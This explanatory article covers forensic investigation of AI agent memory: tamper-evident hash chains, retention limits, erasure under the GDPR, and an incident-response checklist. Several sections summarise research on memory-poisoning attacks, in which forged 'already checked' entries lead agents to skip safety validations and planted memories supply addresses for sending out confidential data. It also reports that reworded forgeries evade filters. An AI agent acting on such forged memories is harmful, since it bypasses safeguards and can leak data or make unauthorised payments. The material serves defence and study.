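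Operators may have a motive to tamper if they expect a lawsuit. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) points out that ordinary monitoring tools for agents assume a cooperative operator who both produces and reads the logs. That assumption is fine for fixing bugs but not for settling a dispute with that operator.

### Forged memories

Karamchandani and colleagues tested forged memories in which the agent appears to have already carried out a safety check. Such an entry looks like one of the agent's own notes and contains no instructions. In the invented supplier case, it might record that someone had already checked the new limit against the contract.

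The researchers used three simulated agents. One was supposed to validate patient data before importing it, another to look up evidence before answering a question, and the third to compare products before buying one. Each trial ran the same task twice, first with an empty memory and then with forged entries. An attack counted as successful only if the agent was careful in the first run and did what the attacker wanted in the second. The paper reports 50 trials for each result, although the confidence interval for its own filter on the shopping agent is consistent with 30.

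| Agent | Models | No defence | Defence that flags unusual entries | The paper's own filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical records | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B | 100% for each | 100% for each | 0% for each |
| Question answering | GPT-4o-mini | 52% | 46% | 6% |
| Shopping | GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 38% | 0% |

Flagging unusual entries helped little because the attacker planted many forgeries that agreed with one another and so no longer looked unusual. Karamchandani and colleagues think the attack worked less well on the last two agents because they had competing evidence, such as product listings, when they made their decisions. A payment agent that has only an invoice and its own memory is more like the medical agent.

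The paper's filter looks for typical phrases and formats, and its designers found that it gave little protection against reworded forgeries. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, confirmed this with their own version of the filter. Reworded forgeries fooled GPT-4o in 295 of 300 trials without the filter and in all 300 with it. They fooled the smaller Llama-3.1-8B in 133 of 300 trials both with and without the filter. Rahman and Kim conclude that more capable models are easier to fool this way, but they tested only three models, two from the same developer and none recent.

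They also tested digital signatures, which prove that an authorised program wrote an entry. Signatures made practically no difference on any model, because the attacker was using a program that had permission to write.

A faithful history can therefore preserve a false memory. In the supplier case, the entry of 50,000 was technically authentic, since the agent wrote it and the store kept it unaltered. But the entry was based on a misread email, which an investigator can find only through the entry's provenance.

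Provenance can also be false, as in the forged-memory study, where the attacker labelled the entries as verified and written by the agent. Such a label is weak evidence if the writer supplies it, but better evidence if the storage service fills it in from the login that made the change, as Anthropic's hosted stores do. According to Anthropic's *Versions de mémoire*, the service records who acted at the time and never updates the record, so it may point to a user or key that no longer exists. Operators should therefore keep a list of who each identifier belonged to.

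Rahman and Kim propose checking memories against a separate log that only the agent's trusted software can write to. The software adds an entry when a safety check actually runs. Before the agent skips a check that its memory records as done, the software looks for a matching entry and runs the check if there is none. None of the forgeries succeeded against this defence. However, it covers only the decisions that a developer connects to it, and its entries never expire, so a contract check from January would still let the agent skip the check in March even if the contract had changed.

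An investigator can check the agent's memories against such a log. If the agent has a memory of checking the contract on 5 March, but the log covers contract checks and shows none for that day, the memory is probably false.

### Signs of poisoning in the order of tool calls

*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) examines whether a log of tool calls alone can reveal that a planted memory caused an action. In these attacks, the memory contains something the agent needs to do harm, such as the address to send confidential data to. If the agent can get the address only by calling a memory tool, it has to read the memory before it can send the data. The agent did so in all 289 successful attacks of this kind, which covered four models and 87 scenario configurations.

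The pattern disappears when the surrounding software puts memories into the context window without a tool call. In one comparison using GPT-4.1, it appeared in all 80 successful attacks in which the agent fetched the memory itself and in none of the 141 in which the software inserted it. Leong considers this comparison only indicative because many of the trials shared the same few scenarios.

An earlier version of the study recommended the pattern as a first filter for attacks. The latest version withdraws that recommendation, because agents often read their memory before sending an ordinary email. In a test with 13 models and 4,160 sessions, between 24.7 and 57.6 per cent of harmless sessions set off the alarm. If 1 session in 100 were an attack, at most 1 alarm in 26 would be genuine. Flagging only messages to outside addresses didn't solve the problem, since it still flagged all 129 legitimate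 business emails sent to such addresses.

Investigation is easier than live detection because the harmful action is already known. A logged read of the supplier's limit just before the payment is a good lead. If no read was logged, the investigator can rule out the memory as a cause only if the operator also logged what the software inserted. Leong notes that standard monitoring formats already allow this.

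### How a hash chain works

A hash chain links the entries of a log in much the same way as Git links commits. Each entry's hash covers the entry itself and the previous hash, so changing one entry affects every later hash. In simplified form, the rule in *Mandato* (2026), a design for logging agents' actions, is

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the content of entry i, H is the hash function and ‖ means that the two parts are joined end to end.

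Real systems use hash functions such as SHA-256, which are too laborious to calculate by hand. This example shows the principle with a simpler function that multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new limit in thousands of euros, and takes the remainder after dividing by 97. The first entry uses 0 as the previous hash.

Suppose someone wants to hide the false limit in the supplier case and changes the middle entry from 50,000 to 5,000.

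| Entry | Original limit | Original hash | Limit after tampering | Correct hash for the altered log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | 5,000 | 7 × 0 + 5 = 5 | 5,000 | 5 |
| 5 March | 50,000 | 7 × 5 + 50 = 85 | 5,000 | 7 × 5 + 5 = 40 |
| 7 March | 5,000 | 7 × 85 + 5 = 600, remainder 18 | 5,000 | 7 × 40 + 5 = 285, remainder 91 |

If the person changes only the limit, the stored hash of 85 no longer matches the entry. If they replace 85 with 40, the hash of the last entry should be 91, but the log still has 18. If they replace that too, all three hashes match. The only way to notice the change is then to compare the new final hash, 91, with a copy of the old one, 18, that the person could not access.

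Detecting a shortened log also requires an outside copy of the log's final value. If someone deletes the entry from 7 March, the two remaining entries are still consistent with each other, but the log ends in 85 instead of 18. The outside copy must be recent, because a copy from 6 March would also be 85 and would match the shortened log.

The toy function is easy to cheat. A limit of 147,000 gives the same hash as 50,000, because the two differ by 97 thousand. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a substitute like this.

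### Tests of hash chains, and what they cannot prove

Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 simulated events at ten positions. A hash chain alone revealed edits and deletions at nine of the ten, missing only the final event, which no later hash covers. It revealed none of the forks. In a fork, someone continues the same log in two ways and shows each version to a different person, and the chain can't reveal this because each version is internally consistent.

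The full system groups events into batches of 100 and publishes one hash per batch on a public blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls. It detected every change, including the forks. The researchers estimate that it costs 2.30 dollars per 100,000 events, and the typical delay was about 48 microseconds per event. Someone who takes over the machine could still alter events recorded since the last published hash, and nothing the machine records after the takeover can be trusted.

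Most operators don't need a blockchain to protect a memory log against tampering. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for an internal audit, and a timestamping service is enough if both sides accept it. *Mandato* proposes that an officially qualified service in the EU timestamp the log at regular intervals. EU law would then presume that the stamped data are intact. The original entries can't be recovered from a published hash, so someone also needs to keep a copy of the log.

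*Mandato* claims that an auditor can verify a log's completeness as well as its integrity, but completeness here can only mean that no recorded entry is missing. Bindschaedler and colleagues say they do not aim to ensure that every event reaches the recorder. A chain built from the agent's tool calls would be intact but would still lack the finance manager's direct edit.

*Janus* (2026) narrows this gap with software that reverses the usual order. It saves the record of a decision first and holds back the action, such as a payment, until the record is safely stored. If an action passes through this gate, a crash can't leave it without a record, but the software can't detect actions that bypass the gate.

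### Retention periods and deleted stores

Most histories disappear without any tampering, because a retention period ends. The limits differ greatly between providers:

| Rule | What it would mean in the supplier case |
|---|---|
| Anthropic guarantees each version for 30 days | The version from 14:00 on 5 March is safe until 4 April |
| Google deletes revisions after 365 days by default | The same change stays readable until 5 March 2027 |
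| After the deletion of a memory, Google keeps its revisions readable for up to 48 hours | If the job had deleted the limit at 02:00 on 7 March, the history could be gone by 02:00 on 9 March |

In the last row, the investigator who starts on the morning of 9 March is already too late, even though the ordinary retention period has 361 days left. Every revision must have an expiry date, but Google Cloud lets operators set a different retention period for a whole Memory Bank instance or for a single request, so neighbouring revisions of one memory can expire at different times.

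Anthropic's guarantee ends if someone deletes the whole store, because nobody can then retrieve its versions, according to Anthropic's *Memory Stores*.

The terms can differ even between products of one company. Claude Tag, which lets people work with Claude in the chat service Slack, has no automatic retention period during its beta, according to Anthropic's *data lifecycle*. Deleting a message in Slack does not remove it from a transcript that already includes it. When an operator deletes the data, Anthropic begins removing it immediately, but copies can remain in routine backups for a limited time. Operators may not be able to access those backups.

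### Redaction, and deletion that leaves the text behind

In Anthropic's stores, redacting an old version clears its text, path, size and content hash, and adds the time of the redaction. An investigator could still see that a change took place at 14:00 on 5 March, but not that the new limit was 50,000.

Blanking the hash is sensible because anyone who had the hash of a short text could work out the text by hashing guesses such as "10,000" and "20,000" until one matched. But without the hash, an investigator can't use the store to check whether someone else's copy of the old text is genuine.

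Some software has the opposite problem and keeps the text of deleted memories. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, examined mem0, an open-source memory program, and found that deleting a memory writes its old text into a history table. In one trial, they searched mem0 for memories about three secrets and deleted every match. None of the remaining live memories mentioned the secrets, but all three were still in the files. This helps an investigator, but not the user who wanted the text erased.

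### Erasure under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about identifiable people. A large company's payment limit is normally not personal data, but the entries that name Weber and Ortiz as approvers are. Article 17 gives people a right to have such data erased "without undue delay" in certain cases, such as when the company no longer needs the data for their original purpose. This right can conflict with an append-only log, which is designed never to remove anything.

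The right has exceptions. A company may keep data as far as necessary to comply with a legal obligation or to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. The company might want to recover money from the supplier after an excessive payment of 42,000 euros, so it has a good argument for keeping the versions from that week. The argument for keeping every version of every memory forever in case of a future dispute is much weaker, because the exception covers only what is necessary.

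A company generally has one month to tell a person what it has done about their erasure request. It can use this time to check whether an investigation needs the data, unless its software carries out such requests automatically.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and that help providers and users monitor the system. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and users to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that Article 12 does not require cryptographic protection against tampering.

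These duties do not apply yet, because the 2026 amendments, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed the high-risk rules (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

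An agent that pays suppliers is probably not high-risk, since that use is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but an agent that ranks job applicants and remembers what recruiters liked probably is. It is unclear how far the logging duty in Article 12 extends to that agent's memory, because the Article does not mention agent memory. A change to the memory can alter how the agent treats applicants, so it could well be an event relevant to identifying risks. But the Article requires a record of events, not copies of earlier states, and a company could argue that the entry "memory updated at 14:00" is enough. An investigator would need the old text, which the Act does not clearly require anyone to keep.

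### Ways to combine a permanent history with erasure

One proposal is to encrypt each entry with its own key and destroy that key when someone asks for erasure. The log remains in place, but the entry's text becomes unreadable, even in backups that are hard to edit. However, agents copy information from one memory to another, so the erased information can remain readable in other entries.

Ameur and colleagues measured this by planting 71 secrets in long conversations. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote an agent's memory from the conversations, and the researchers then erased the messages containing the secrets. They assumed an attacker had all the files and the current keys.

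| Method of erasure | Secrets the attacker could still learn about |
|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 of 71 |
| A separate key for each message or memory | 67 of 71 |
| Keys that depend on the sources of each memory | 0 of 71 |

When memories had separate keys, the model copied 60 of the secrets word for word into summaries and extracted facts, which had their own keys. In the Linera system, a memory's key depends on the keys of everything in the model's input when it wrote that memory. Destroying one message's key therefore makes everything derived from that message unreadable, without a search for copies.

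The price is that Linera also erases memories that have nothing to do with the secret. If an operator erases a random share p of all messages, a memory that draws on f messages survives with a probability of about

(1 − p)ᶠ

If 1 per cent of messages are deleted, a memory based on 4 messages has a 96 per cent chance of surviving, while one based on 100 messages has a 37 per cent chance. In the experiment, deleting 1 per cent of messages destroyed 73.0 per cent of the derived memories when the model had summarised whole sessions, but 3.8 per cent when it had worked from four messages at a time. Having the model write new memories from the surviving messages restored most of the lost usefulness.

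In the supplier case, the agent had read the supplier's email when it recorded the limit as 50,000, and the consolidation job had read that entry when it changed the limit to 5,000. Erasing the email this way would make both versions unreadable, including the current, correct limit of 5,000. The times, sizes and links between entries would survive, so an investigator could see that both versions came from the email but not what they contained.

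Destroying a key erases the data only if no copy of the key remains, so it fails if the operator has backed up old keys together with the data. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' system, software can calculate each event's key from the key of its batch, so the operator also has to destroy or replace the batch key. According to their paper, whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining metadata can still identify someone.

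A simpler method is to replace the deleted text with a redaction marker, which keeps the entry's place in the sequence so that a later investigator doesn't mistake the gap for a period without changes. In a hash chain, the log can cover a hash of the text instead of the text itself, so the chain can still be verified after the text is removed. Short texts can be guessed from their hashes, so the software should add a random number to each text before hashing it and destroy that number when the text is deleted. The time of a change and the name of its author may still be personal data.

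*MemLineage* (2026) describes an append-only log for agent memory in which deletion, by design, does not destroy any data. This helps investigators, but an operator with users in the EU would have to add a way to remove personal content.

A restricted hold preserves the most. The operator moves the relevant versions to a separate place that the agent cannot read, gives access only to the people handling the incident, and sets a date for reviewing whether to delete them. Similarly, Article 18 of the GDPR sometimes allows a company to store data but do little else with them. The Article mainly lets people limit the use of their own data, so a company that holds data for its own legal claim would rely on the exception in Article 17.

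A hold is the best choice for the days around a known incident because it keeps the full text. Key destruction suits data that nobody will need again. It is irreversible, so the operator should first check that no hold covers the data.

### What to do after an incident

If the agent could do more harm, the operator should first withdraw its access to payments or other tools. This does not change the memory. The rest can follow in this order:

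1. **Suspend everything that changes or deletes memory.** This includes the agent itself, consolidation jobs, cleanup of old versions, backup rotation and automatic erasure. The operator should avoid restarting the agent, since in OpenClaw this can delete logs. A provider's own retention period will usually keep running, so it sets the deadline for the next step.
2. **Copy the stores and indexes, starting with whatever expires first.** If someone deleted a memory from Google's service within the past 48 hours, its revisions come before everything else. The copy should include all versions, the search indexes, the session transcripts, the action logs and the list of users and keys behind the author identifiers. If the store is encrypted, the copy is useless without the keys, which belong in a separate, secure place.
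3. **Record a hash of each copy and give the hashes to an outsider,** for example the company's lawyer. The hashes can reveal later changes to the copies, but not tampering that happened before the operator made them.
4. **Record how far each machine's clock is off.** The operator compares the memory service, the agent's machine and the payment system with one reliable clock and notes the differences. A clock that is two minutes fast on 9 March may have been correct on 6 March, so the machines' own records of clock adjustments are worth copying too.
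5. **Write down why the company is keeping the data,** who may see them and when it will review the hold. This is also the time to check any erasure requests that arrived before or during the incident.
6. **Permit the repair.** The operator can now correct the supplier's limit or roll back the live store. In a system such as ChronoMem, where rollback deletes later versions, the copies may be the only remaining record of them.
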